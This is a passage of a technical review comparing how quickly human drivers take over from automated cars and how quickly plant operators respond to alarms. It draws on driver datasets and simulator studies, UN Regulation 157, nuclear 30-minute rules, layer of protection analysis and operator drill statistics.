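Drivers made most takeovers for reasons unrelated to a failure or a hazard, often to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. After filtering these out and reviewing the rest by hand, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle. The sorting involved some judgement, since a second labelling of 325 clips matched the first only 79.4% of the time.

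In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. For takeovers that involved braking, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 s after disengagement. This figure comes from a curve averaged over many takeovers, so it is not a reaction time.

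Wang and Zhou also estimated how long the conflicts lasted. They counted a conflict as resolved once, for at least a second, the gap had stopped shrinking or time-to-collision had returned to its earlier level. The median was 2.1 s, and about a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after 5 s. These estimates assume that conflicts in which the sensors lost the vehicle ahead would have resolved at the same rate as the others.

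It would be easy to read the 78.5% as a sign that drivers made things worse, but time-to-collision can keep falling while a driver is braking adequately. Its rate of change is:

−1 + s × b / c²

Time-to-collision starts to rise only when the driver's car brakes harder than the car ahead by more than c²/s, where s is the gap between them and c is the closing speed. Avoiding a collision takes only half that difference, c²/(2s).

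With a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, any steady braking above 0.625 m/s² prevents a collision, but time-to-collision rises immediately only if braking exceeds 1.25 m/s². If a driver brakes at 1 m/s², time-to-collision falls from 4 s to about 3.9 s over the first 1.1 s and then recovers. This driver avoids a collision, and the gap never falls below 7.5 m, but the driver could still count towards the 78.5%.

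The choice of cases also raises the figure. If a car is still closing the gap at disengagement, its time-to-collision has often been falling already, and a brief delay in braking is enough to produce a new minimum. The share was 62.5% across all 3,827 takeovers with measurements from before and after, including those where the gap was no longer closing. The data cannot establish what would have happened if the automation had stayed on. They do show that the situation often takes a second or more to improve after the driver takes control.

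Some takeovers were clearly dangerous. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases separately and found that in 323 of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 40% of these, time-to-collision dropped below 2 s after the takeover, and in 17% the driver braked harder than 5 m/s². In 97 of the 323, a vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded sensor data, or appeared there late or inconsistently. Wang and Zhou could not determine which component was responsible, or whether a factory system had made the same mistake.

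They also studied what prompts drivers to take over. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 takeovers, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven in the seconds before a takeover. They compared the simulated and actual driving using *looming*, the inverse of time-to-collision, which grows as a car closes in faster or from a shorter distance. Drivers were more likely to take over when looming was greater than in the simulation. Each additional 0.01 per second raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. This fits the idea that people intervene when the automation brakes later than they would. However, adding this measure hardly improved the model's predictions of individual takeovers. Its score rose from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

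ADAS-TO has strong selection effects. Many of the recordings come from volunteers who use openpilot and share their data, and they probably know more about driver assistance than the average car owner. Some contributed far more clips than others. More importantly, a clip exists only if the automation disengaged, which usually means that somebody intervened. Drivers who never noticed the danger, as in some crashes involving hands-free driving, are likely to be missing, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often people fail to take over. Takeovers at Level 3 would probably go worse than those in the dataset, because a driver who has been reading knows less about the traffic than one who is supposed to be watching it.

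### Situation awareness and spare capacity

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) compares two explanations for why some drivers handle the car better than others after taking back control. The first is *situation awareness*, which is how well drivers perceive and understand their surroundings and anticipate what will happen next. The second is *spare capacity*, which is the difference between what a driver can handle and what the task demands.

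In one simulator experiment, 57 people each took over driving nine times at 100 km/h, with 7 s before they would reach a crash ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task, in which participants had to recognise when a box returned to an earlier position. They measured awareness and capacity with eye tracking and with questionnaires after each takeover. The experiment produced 466 usable takeovers.

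The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to predict each result from the driver's characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. They added awareness or capacity as an input and measured how much the typical prediction error fell.

| Result to be predicted | Change in error with awareness | Change in error with spare capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to look at the road | −9.7% | not significant |
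| Time to press the button for manual control | −9.2% | not significant |
| Takeover time | −5.6% | −11.8% |
| Maximum steering angle | not significant | −10.0% |
| Maximum deceleration | not significant | −13.1% |
| Minimum time-to-collision | not significant | not significant |
| Driver's satisfaction with the takeover | −16.3% | −37.1% |

Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings looked up and pressed the button sooner. Those with more spare capacity made their first deliberate input sooner and controlled the car more smoothly. This resembles Zeeb and colleagues' distinction between physical readiness and understanding, although their high-risk drivers were physically ready no later than the others.

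The evidence for spare capacity is weaker than the table suggests. Participants rated their capability and the difficulty of the task after the takeover, so some may have rated the task as demanding because they had just braked hard. The analysis also treats frequent mirror-checking as a sign of low capacity, although a careful driver checks the mirrors before changing lanes. Of these measures, minimum time-to-collision is the most closely related to crashes, and neither explanation helped predict it.

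### How much time is too much

A longer time budget should improve both the takeover and the driving that follows, up to a point. Liang and colleagues describe the relation between time budget and outcome as an inverted U. With a very short budget, drivers overreact or crash. Results improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, level off, and then slowly get worse.

The rising side of this curve has good support, but support for the falling side depends on which outcome is measured. In the reviewed studies, safety mostly stops improving with long budgets but does not clearly deteriorate, while the takeover becomes less efficient and some drivers may dismiss the early request as a false alarm. Comfort does not always peak early, since older participants in one experiment preferred 45 s over 15 s. The review presents the curve as a qualitative hypothesis and proposes experiments to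 measure it.

To set an adaptive budget, a car has to predict the takeover time and then add a buffer for the manoeuvre. The prediction can use the traffic, the car's speed, and data from cameras and sensors that register where the driver's eyes, hands and feet are. It could also use heart rate and similar signals, but these are noisy and less well tested. A statistical model learns from earlier takeovers how these inputs relate to takeover time, and researchers check its predictions on takeovers left out of the training data.

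Such predictions are still rough. In the experiment with 57 drivers, the typical error was 1.31 s when the model used only the driver's characteristics. Including awareness and capacity reduced it to 1.12 s, but some of that information came from the questionnaires, and a car could not have those answers before issuing the request. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.31 s, one takeover in twenty would take at least 2.2 s longer than predicted. The real share is probably higher because takeover times have a long tail. The buffer has to allow for this error and still leave time for the manoeuvre.

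How long should the buffer be? Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, addressed this with an experiment that has the same design and number of drivers, and is evidently the same one. After each takeover, participants said how many seconds more or less they would have liked. From their answers, the researchers derived a simple rule:

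- If the predicted takeover time is 3 s or less, add 6.35 s.
- If it is longer than 3 s, add 5.30 s.

A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2 s would get 8.35 s, and one who needs 5 s would get 10.30 s. However, the rule gives 9.35 s to a driver predicted to take 3.0 s and only 8.4 s to one predicted to take 3.1 s. A real system would need to smooth out this drop so that the slower driver doesn't get less time.

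The rule matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed budget of 7 s, with an average error 13% smaller. This is a weak test, because nobody drove with an adaptive budget and the buffers came from the same participants' answers. Participants also generally wanted more than 7 s, so a fixed budget of 9 s might have done better than 7 s too.

The paper also concludes that buffers of 5 to 6 s give the best results. But every budget in the experiment was 7 s, so a buffer of 6 s means only that the driver took over after 1 s. The data cannot separate the benefit of more time from the benefit of being a quick driver, and they contain no buffers above 7 s that could show whether more time helps. A more informative experiment, reported in Liang and colleagues' review, varied the buffer itself, comparing 3, 4, 5 and 6 s. Drivers needed at least 4 s to keep collisions below a preset rate.

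Adaptation also requires the car to detect the problem in advance. A car approaching a motorway exit can issue the request earlier if it predicts a slow response, but it cannot do so when another car suddenly cuts in.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Current rules for Level 3 cars use fixed minimum times. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. It came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which mostly restricted these systems to traffic jams. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

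The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. From the period before the request to the halt, it works as follows:

1. While the system is driving, it monitors whether the driver is available. It must detect at least two signs of this within the last 30 s, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 s it must issue a takeover request.
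2. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop first if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the system issues the request as soon as it detects the problem.
3. The car keeps driving during the request. It may slow down, but may not stop unless the situation requires it. After 4 s at the latest, it must intensify the warning and add a signal that the driver can feel.
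4. The driver takes over, for example by steering or by braking with a hand on the wheel. Merely taking hold of the wheel is enough only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking where they are looking.
5. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, but no earlier than 10 s after the start of the request. It may begin immediately after a severe failure.
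6. In the basic version of this manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over. Otherwise the car comes to a standstill and the system switches off.

The attentiveness check in step 4 only partly addresses the problem that Zeeb and colleagues identified, because a driver can look at the road without understanding the situation.

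The car must wait at least 10 s for the driver to respond, but this does not guarantee that a hazard is at least 10 s away. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve by itself, whether or not it has issued a request. Under this regulation, the car must therefore handle an obstacle that appears 5 or 7 s ahead, as in many simulator experiments. The harder requirement is that the car must normally keep driving safely for 10 s after finding a reason to hand over. This is easy before a planned exit but more difficult when the lane markings have disappeared or a sensor is failing.

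UN working groups have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems for a vote in June 2026. It would require manufacturers to make a documented case that their system is safe, undergo audits and report how their vehicles perform on the road. It would not set detailed limits for one type of system.

### Whether ten seconds are enough

According to Liang and colleagues, Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 s to resume control. This is far longer than the average takeover time in urgent experiments, but the slowest drivers matter more than the average. In the illustrative distribution with a median of 6 s and a σ of 0.5, 15% of drivers need more than 10 s. Under Regulation 157, these drivers can still take over while the car is braking, so they do not necessarily fail.

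Braking at 4 m/s², a car takes another 4.2 s to stop from 60 km/h and 9 s from 130 km/h. That gives the driver about 14 s and 19 s in total, respectively.

| Speed | Distance during the first 10 s | Braking distance | Time until standstill | Share of drivers who need longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 14 s | 4% |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 19 s | 1% |

If another 2% of drivers never respond, about 6% of requests at 60 km/h and 3% at 130 km/h would end with the car stopped on the road. The real figures could be lower, since hard braking is itself a strong warning and driver monitoring should catch many people who are falling asleep. They could also be higher if the tail is longer than in the assumed lognormal distribution. A longer wait would prevent some of these stops, but it would not help an unconscious driver.

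Drivers who take over during the braking phase create a different risk. They may have looked up only seconds earlier, and now have to control a car that is slowing sharply in traffic. Their takeovers count as successful, but these drivers are likely to have the widest gap between being physically ready to drive and understanding the situation.

### Whether stopping in lane is safe

In a traffic jam, stopping in lane is a reasonable last resort because other vehicles are slow and their drivers expect traffic to stop. The original 60 km/h limit mostly confined the manoeuvre to such conditions.

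Stopping in the lane is much riskier at motorway speed. A following car at 130 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 109 m to stop, plus 54 m if its driver takes 1.5 s to react. Drivers can manage this on a clear, straight road, where they can also see the hazard lights and the car slowing down, but it is harder at night, on a wet road or beyond a bend. A driver behind a lorry may not see the stopped car until the lorry swerves around it, much like the SUV in the experiment by Zeeb and colleagues. The danger lasts as long as the car stays there, and the person inside may be asleep or ill.

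Driving on to an exit or hard shoulder, instead of braking in lane, gets the car out of the traffic, but it relies for longer on a system that has already reached its limits. Changing lanes also requires a reliable view of the traffic behind. The system can probably drive on safely if it issued the takeover request because the motorway ends in a kilometre, but if a sensor has failed, braking in lane may be the safest option left.

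A sensibly designed car would therefore stop in its lane or drive to a safer place, depending on which of its systems still work. How much this would reduce crashes depends on how often Level 3 cars stop in traffic and how often another vehicle hits them. ADAS-TO does not contain those rates because it covers only Level 2 takeovers.

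## How long plant operators take to respond to alarms

Operators of chemical and nuclear plants usually have minutes to respond to an alarm, while the driver of an automated car has seconds. Operators also have more to do, since they must work out from instruments what is happening inside closed vessels, often while other alarms are sounding, and may have to send a colleague across the site to turn a valve by hand.

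### From the sensor to the valve

Suppose a tank is filling with petrol when its level controller fails and the inlet valve stays open. When a sensor detects that the level has passed a preset limit, the control system sounds an alarm. The operator has to notice the alarm, check that it is real, find out why the level is rising and send a command to close a valve. The valve then takes time to close.

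*Process safety time* is the time from the fault to the hazardous event, here an overflow, if nobody does anything. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) takes this definition from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries. The *maximum allowable response time* starts later, when the level reaches the alarm limit, and ends at the last moment when an operator's action can still prevent the overflow.

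In this example, the level rises by 5 cm a minute and the alarm sounds when it is 1 m below the rim, so the tank overflows 20 minutes after the alarm. If the fault occurred 10 minutes before the alarm, the process safety time is 30 minutes. The valve takes 2 minutes to close, assuming for simplicity that petrol flows in at the full rate until then. The operator therefore has to send the command within 18 minutes of the alarm, which is the maximum allowable response time.

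| Step | Few other alarms | Many other alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 1 min | 8 min |
| Diagnosis | 8 min | 8 min |
| Action | 3 min | 3 min |
| Valve closure | 2 min | 2 min |
| Total | 14 min | 21 min |
| Margin before overflow | 6 min | none (1 min too late) |

After noticing the alarm, the operator in the last column works as well as the other one, but the tank overflows for a minute. If the tank is 20 m across, about 16 m³ of petrol spills.

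Engineers differ in how they count the valve's closing time. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, include it in the maximum allowable response time. (An IPL is an independent protection layer, a safeguard that works even if the others fail.) They would compare the full 14 minutes with 20, which gives the same 6-minute margin as comparing the operator's own 12 minutes with 18. Comparing 14 with 18 would count the valve's closing time twice.

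Akintoye and Harrow estimate the available time by dividing the distance between the alarm limit and the dangerous value by the rate of change. For the tank, 1 m divided by 5 cm a minute gives 20 minutes. They call this the process safety time, but they count from the alarm, while the standard counts from the fault, so a figure under that name may or may not include the time before the alarm. Since real processes rarely change at a constant rate, they then check the estimate with a simulation of the plant.

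Akintoye and Harrow applied this method to a distillation column that separates xylene from other hydrocarbons. One simulated fault blocked the vapour outlet, and the pressure rose from the alarm limit of 0.9 bar towards the design limit of 5.3 bar. A second overheated a gas compressor, and a third drained the bottom of the column. All three left operators far less time to respond than the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, recommends as a minimum for safety alarms. They concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safeguard against any of these faults.

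Engineers can give operators more time by setting the alarm limit lower. In the tank, lowering it by 50 cm would add 10 minutes. But the alarm would sound more often during normal filling, and operators who hear many false alarms may stop trusting them. Faster flow also shortens the available time. If petrol enters twice as fast, the original limit leaves only 10 minutes, so even the 14-minute response comes too late.

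### Alarm floods

Operators are most likely to notice an alarm late when one disturbance sets off many other alarms. The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Britain's Health and Safety Executive summarises its investigation in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. An electrical storm upset several units that morning, and lightning started a fire in one of them. Staff shut down most of the connected units but kept the catalytic cracker running.

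Flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. When the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded about five hours after the trouble began.

HSE found that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. According to exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a consultancy paper that cites the investigation report, 275 alarms reached the operators in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Assuming it takes 10 seconds to read and dismiss an alarm, they would have needed 46 minutes to get through them all. At that rate, 42 earlier alarms would delay detection in the tank example by 7 minutes.

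The flood of alarms was one of several causes, and possibly not the main one. It came at the end of a problem that had been building for hours, and even without it, an operator would have seen a valve that appeared to be open. HSE also blames screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

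ISA-18.2, a standard on alarm management, sets targets for how many alarms one operator should receive. exida gives the values from the 2009 edition:

| Measure | Very likely acceptable | Maximum manageable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms per day | about 150 | about 300 |
| Alarms per hour, on average | about 6 | about 12 |
| Alarms per 10 minutes, on average | about 1 | about 2 |

Under the standard's separate target for alarm floods, fewer than 1% of 10-minute periods should contain more than 10 alarms. In the final 11 minutes at Milford Haven, alarms came at about 125 times the maximum manageable rate.

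A plant can meet the flood target and still average up to 1.4 floods a day, because a day has 144 periods of 10 minutes. Floods tend to happen during upsets, when a missed alarm is most dangerous. The average alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an operator will notice a critical alarm.

Several changes can reduce alarm floods. A short delay before an alarm sounds or clears prevents a reading near the limit from setting it off repeatedly. exida cites a study in which such delays, along with other configuration changes, cut the alarm rate by 45% to 90%. A control system can also suppress alarms that mean nothing in the current state of the plant, such as low flow from a pump that somebody has switched off. Operators can "shelve" an unimportant alarm, which hides it for perhaps half an hour. Suppression and shelving can hide an alarm that matters, so exida recommends controlling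 who may shelve alarms and which ones.

### The nuclear 30-minute rule

ONR's rule is that a plant should manage without its operators for about 30 minutes. Designers should therefore make safety systems start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response within that time, and must give them enough capacity to work unaided for the whole period. A cooling system, for example, must hold enough water that nobody has to intervene during those 30 minutes.

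In ONR's fault timeline, T2 is the earliest point at which a safety analysis may assume that an operator starts acting. T2 is 30 minutes after the plant alerts the operator, or later if diagnosis and planning take longer. Suppose the plant needs a safety system at 0 minutes and alerts the operators at 2 minutes. Analysts estimate that the operators will be ready to act at 14 minutes and that the action will take 5 minutes. The analysis must still assume that they start no earlier than 32 minutes and finish no earlier than 37, so the plant must be able to go at least 37 minutes without the completed action. The 18 minutes between 14 and 32 are a margin in case the estimate is wrong.

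The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also uses 30 minutes, but counts from the initiating event. For many faults, the alarm follows almost at once, so the starting point makes little difference. But if a slow leak triggers an alarm only after 10 minutes, WENRA's rule gives the operators 20 minutes to respond, while ONR's gives them 30, so the plant must cope without them for 40 minutes after the leak begins. WENRA's rule covers only reactors, while ONR's also covers other nuclear facilities.

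Both regulators allow exceptions to the 30-minute rule. WENRA accepts operator actions within that time if the plant's owner can justify them and staff regularly practise the written procedures in a full-scope simulator. ONR judges older plants case by case. Their owners must show that automation is not reasonably practicable and that operators have enough time, clear alarms, simple actions and feedback on whether the action worked. Owners of simpler facilities may argue that the rule has little value there because few things can go wrong. At some chemical facilities on nuclear sites, the right response is to make the process safe and leave, which may take less than 30 minutes.

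The 30-minute rule also does not apply when analysts estimate the probability of an accident or analyse severe accidents beyond what the plant was designed for. In both cases they use realistic response times. For severe accidents, ONR tells inspectors to treat claims about early operator action with considerable caution, because operators will have met such events only in exercises and perhaps in limited simulations.

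Actions in the plant take longer because staff have to pass on the instruction and walk to the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes as a possible minimum. ONR has no such figure, but for actions directed from the control room it wants analysts to allow 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, then add the time for communication, travel and the action itself. ONR warns that 60 minutes may not be enough.

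### Why operators must not cancel a correct safety action

Under ONR's principles, operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically, and may step in if it fails to work properly. But during the 30 minutes, the design should prevent them from switching off or weakening a working system while the signal that triggered it persists.

Operators who misread a fault early on may believe that a safety system is making things worse, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979 when they cut back the emergency cooling. Cancelling a necessary shutdown can destroy the reactor, a far worse consequence than the production lost by letting an unnecessary one continue. Operators may also be under commercial pressure to keep the plant running. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts early action for commercial reasons only if that action cannot defeat a correctly working safety system.

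The drawback is that a faulty sensor could trigger a safety system and keep it running against the operators' better judgement. This is still usually the safer error, but the principle helps only when the safety action is correct. Designers therefore have to make the triggering signal reliable and show operators whether the system is doing what it should.

A fixed period stops designers from avoiding automation by making optimistic assumptions about how fast people think. But operators' performance does not change sharply at 30 minutes. The people at Milford Haven had hours and still did not stop the flow, so time helps only if operators can use it to find out what is wrong.

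### Time required and time available

American standards focus more on comparing the time an action requires with the time available. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the current edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8, contains methods for calculating, validating and documenting the time requirements of manual actions.

Earlier editions were closer to a fixed rule. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper on updating the standard, describes the 1984 edition as a set of simple timing tests that designers used in early design work to decide whether a safety system could rely on an operator or had to start automatically. The tests included conservative margins, which a working group later checked against industry data. The 1994 edition, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator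 Actions*, still required an action to meet set time requirements before a safety analysis could count on it, but noted that operators should normally be faster than its criteria.

*Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) compares the time available for an action with the time required to complete it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote the report for staff who review plans for operators to work outside the control room during a fire, for example by opening a valve by hand to keep the reactor safely shut down. The time available runs from the cue for the action to when harm would occur without it. The time required includes diagnosis, fetching tools and procedures, walking to the equipment, doing the work and checking that it had the intended effect.

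The NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if operators can complete it in the time available, even if they succeed in only one attempt out of three. An action is reliable if different crews can complete it repeatedly and with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions, which a single successful demonstration cannot show.

The difference matters because a demonstration leaves out much of what makes a real fire difficult. Smoke may slow people down, hoses may block the route and colleagues may get in each other's way. Operators may meet a locked door or a stiff handwheel, or have to put on breathing apparatus that some of them find hard to work in. During a demonstration in a running plant, they may only be able to pretend to turn the valve. The NRC asks for extra time to cover all these delays instead of calculating each one.

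The amount of analysis an action needs depends on the time margin. If operators have several hours for a simple task away from the fire, a brief justification may be enough. If they have at most tens of minutes for a complicated task, NRC warns that a simple pass-or-fail comparison may not be possible, because the outcome depends too much on uncertain details.

British and American regulators both compare the time operators need with the time available. Under the American approach, a well-tested 10-minute action with a sufficient margin could be acceptable, but ONR would still want a new plant to manage without it for 30 minutes. The British rule is safer if estimates of response time tend to be optimistic, but it costs more and may lead to automating actions that operators would have handled.

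### Why chemical plants assume one failure in ten

Chemical engineers often combine a plant's safeguards in a *layer of protection analysis*. They estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply this by the probability that each safeguard fails. In an example from exida, cooling water fails once every two years. A fire follows only if the process design (0.01), the operator (0.2) and the relief valve (0.07) all fail to prevent the release and the released material ignites (0.3):

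0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.000021 fires per year

That is about one fire in 48,000 years. If the operator never succeeded, it would be one in about 9,500 years.

exida uses 0.2 in this example, but a more common assumption is 0.1, meaning that the operator fails to respond correctly and in time once in ten alarms. Its conditions for 0.1 are clear indications of the problem, trained operators who always monitor the process, and more than 20 minutes to act. If any condition is missing, the analyst should assume that the operator always fails. A value of 0.01 requires operators to have practised the response until it is automatic, which exida says plants rarely achieve.

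Bridges and colleagues add that the operator's response has to be independent of the other safeguards and of whatever caused the problem. A person who opened the wrong valve may be tired or confused, so the analysis cannot assume that the same person will notice and correct the mistake. An alarm cannot count as a separate safeguard if it comes from the control system that failed. The plant also needs a written troubleshooting guide, training for every operator who might be on duty, and regular tests and audits.

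They usually want more than 5 minutes for a response that operators can make entirely from the control room, and more than 10 minutes for work in the plant. They also want the maximum allowable response time to be no more than half the process safety time. This last condition works better as a cap on how much time the designer may plan to use, because read literally it would be easier to meet if the alarm came later, which makes no sense. The tank's process safety time is 30 minutes, so the cap is 15 minutes and the normal response of 14 minutes only just fits.

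These limits are those of one consultancy. Bridges and colleagues take their general conditions from a 2015 guideline by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, but cite their own firm's database for the time limits. Much of their advice on testing operators was in a draft of that guideline and did not make it into the published book. Other recommended minimum times are longer:

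| Source | Minimum time | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bridges and colleagues | more than 5 min | response from the control room only |
| Bridges and colleagues | more than 10 min | response in the plant |
| Bridges and colleagues | 15 min | assuming 0.1 on expert judgement alone |
| exida | more than 20 min | assuming 0.1 |
| EEMUA 191, cited by Akintoye and Harrow | 20 to 30 min | safety alarms |
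| ONR | about 30 min | nuclear safety systems |

The numbers differ partly because the 5-minute figure is for a plain signal and a simple process, while a reactor operator may face many possible faults. But chemical engineers' own tests also differ enough that a 6-minute response would pass one and fail another.

The figure of 0.1 is based partly on an older estimate for nuclear control rooms that Bridges and colleagues cite. It gives operators a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis if they have 10 minutes and a 99% chance if they have 40. If these figures describe how long diagnosis takes, and the times follow a lognormal distribution (the long-tailed curve that also suits driver takeovers), the median would be only 1.8 minutes. The spread would be wide, with σ = 1.33 compared with the 0.5 assumed for drivers, so one diagnosis in a hundred would take over 40 minutes.

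In the tank example, an operator who notices the alarm after 1 minute has 14 minutes left for diagnosis, and this distribution gives a failure probability of about 6%. If the alarm flood delays detection to 8 minutes, only 7 minutes remain and the probability rises to 16%, so the flood alone would be enough to raise it above 0.1.

Bridges and colleagues also have a formula for adjusting the failure probability to conditions at a site. It starts with a minimum of 0.0008 and multiplies this by a practice factor, where n is the number of times a year that an operator responds to the alarm, in drills or for real:

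(250/n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n/1000)²

For one practice a year, the factor is about 27, which gives a failure probability of 0.022. The analyst then multiplies this probability by further factors for poor conditions. High stress doubles it and slight fatigue doubles it again, to 0.088, which is just within the 0.1 limit.

Bridges and colleagues describe written procedures that are 75% accurate or less as normal in the process industry. In the formula, such procedures multiply the probability of failure by 20. With slight fatigue and no added stress, the result is 0.88. High stress would push it above 1, the maximum for a probability, so the formula cannot be accurate in bad conditions. It still suggests that a failure probability of 0.1 describes a well-run site rather than a typical one. Bridges and colleagues put the best performance observed for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm at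 one failure in ten "or a little better".

### What drills have measured

A plant can test whether its operators respond to alarms in time by running drills. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. The person running the drill picked an operator at random, handed them a card describing a critical alarm and timed the response. The operator passed by completing the right action within the maximum allowable response time. The times are published without a unit but are evidently in minutes.

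| Company | Alarms tested | Drills | Average response for each alarm | Time limit | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 18 | 2.2 to 2.3 min | 10 min | 0 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 4.9 to 6.3 min | 15 or 30 min | 0 |
| C | 6 | 60 | 4.9 to 7.0 min | 15 min | 0 |

The average time over all the drills was 5 minutes, and no alarm had an average above half its limit. Five minutes is one-sixth of the 30 minutes that ONR allows, but the drills do not show that the nuclear rule is too cautious. Each drill began after detection and involved one known alarm in a chemical plant. The results also contain only averages, while a safety rule has to cover the slowest operators on a bad day.

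The results are more useful for planning ordinary alarm responses. When they have no measurements, Bridges and colleagues allow 5 minutes for deciding what to do in a simple process and 10 in a complex one, then add time for detection and action. Trained operators who faced a single clear alarm were often faster than that.

### How many drills are enough

Zero failures in a few drills do not mean the failure probability is zero. If operators fail with probability p, the chance that they succeed in n independent drills is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, they would pass 28 drills in a row 5.2% of the time and 29 drills 4.7% of the time. So 29 successes in a row are just enough to support a failure probability below 0.1 at 95% confidence. Supporting a probability below 0.01 at the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row.

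The lower value is hard to justify because collecting enough drill results takes so long. Bridges and colleagues expect each operator to do about one drill a year for each critical alarm. A plant with ten operators would need three years to collect 29 results for one alarm and thirty years to collect 299. By then it would probably have replaced much of the equipment and most of the staff.

A good team can also fail the test. If its true failure probability is 0.05, half the permitted value, it has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 drills without a mistake. A team that fails once can still show a value below 0.1 by succeeding in 45 of 46 drills. But the plant has to choose the number of drills beforehand, because if it kept testing until the results looked good, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

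None of the twelve alarms in the three companies' data meets this standard by itself. Five successful drills are compatible with a failure probability of up to 45%, and twelve successful drills, the most for any alarm, are compatible with one of up to 22%. All 98 drills together support a failure probability below about 3%, but only if the alarms and operators are similar enough to combine. Bridges and colleagues argue that they are, because people respond to similar alarms in similar ways. They suggest that testing 5% to 10% of the combinations of operator and task may be enough.

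Combining results from different alarms can hide a dangerous exception. If operators fail 1% of the time on nine alarms and 50% of the time on a tenth, perhaps because its valve is hard to reach, the average failure rate is only about 6%. That looks acceptable, but the tenth alarm gives little protection. Combining results is more convincing when the alarms require the same kind of action and the plant has tested each one at least a few times.

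### Why announced drills flatter operators

An operator who knows that a drill is coming can read the procedure beforehand and stay close to the controls. The three companies partly avoided this by giving little warning and testing people on every shift. But the card told operators that there was an alarm and how long they had, so the drill skipped the step of noticing the alarm, which is what fails in an alarm flood. Bridges and colleagues state that the tests did not measure this step.

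Real danger also causes stress, so Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the failure rate observed in drills. This has no effect if the drills had no failures, so it is better to double the upper limit on the failure rate that the drills support. To show a failure probability below 0.1 under stress, a plant would then need to show one below 0.05 in drills, which takes 59 drills without a failure.

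The 98 drills would pass this stricter test, since doubling 3% gives 6%. But if operators also missed one alarm in twenty, the overall failure probability could be as high as 11%, and the drills would no longer support the usual figure of 0.1, or 10%.

Plants could measure response times more accurately by starting drills with an unannounced simulated alarm on the operator's own screen, among other alarms, and timing the whole response from the alarm until the valve is closed. Having operators walk to the valve also reveals practical problems, such as a missing wrench or a locked handwheel. Some conditions are too dangerous to reproduce, so plants still have to add time to their measurements to account for them, as the NRC does for fires.

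## How trust affects whether people intervene

Many failures come without a takeover request or plant alarm to signal that people have to act. The person supervising the system then has to notice the problem and conclude that the automation will not deal with it. Whether they do depends partly on how much they trust the automation.

### Calibrated trust and complacency

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives the usual definitions. Trust is the attitude that something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It is *calibrated* if it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a system too much tend towards *overreliance*, which means leaving it to handle situations that it cannot, and those who trust it too little tend towards *underuse*, such as switching it off or ignoring its correct warnings.

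*Complacency* is a drop in performance caused by a person not monitoring the automation closely enough. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, draws on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for this description. The report cites evidence of complacency from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are also worse at detecting failures when the automation rarely fails.

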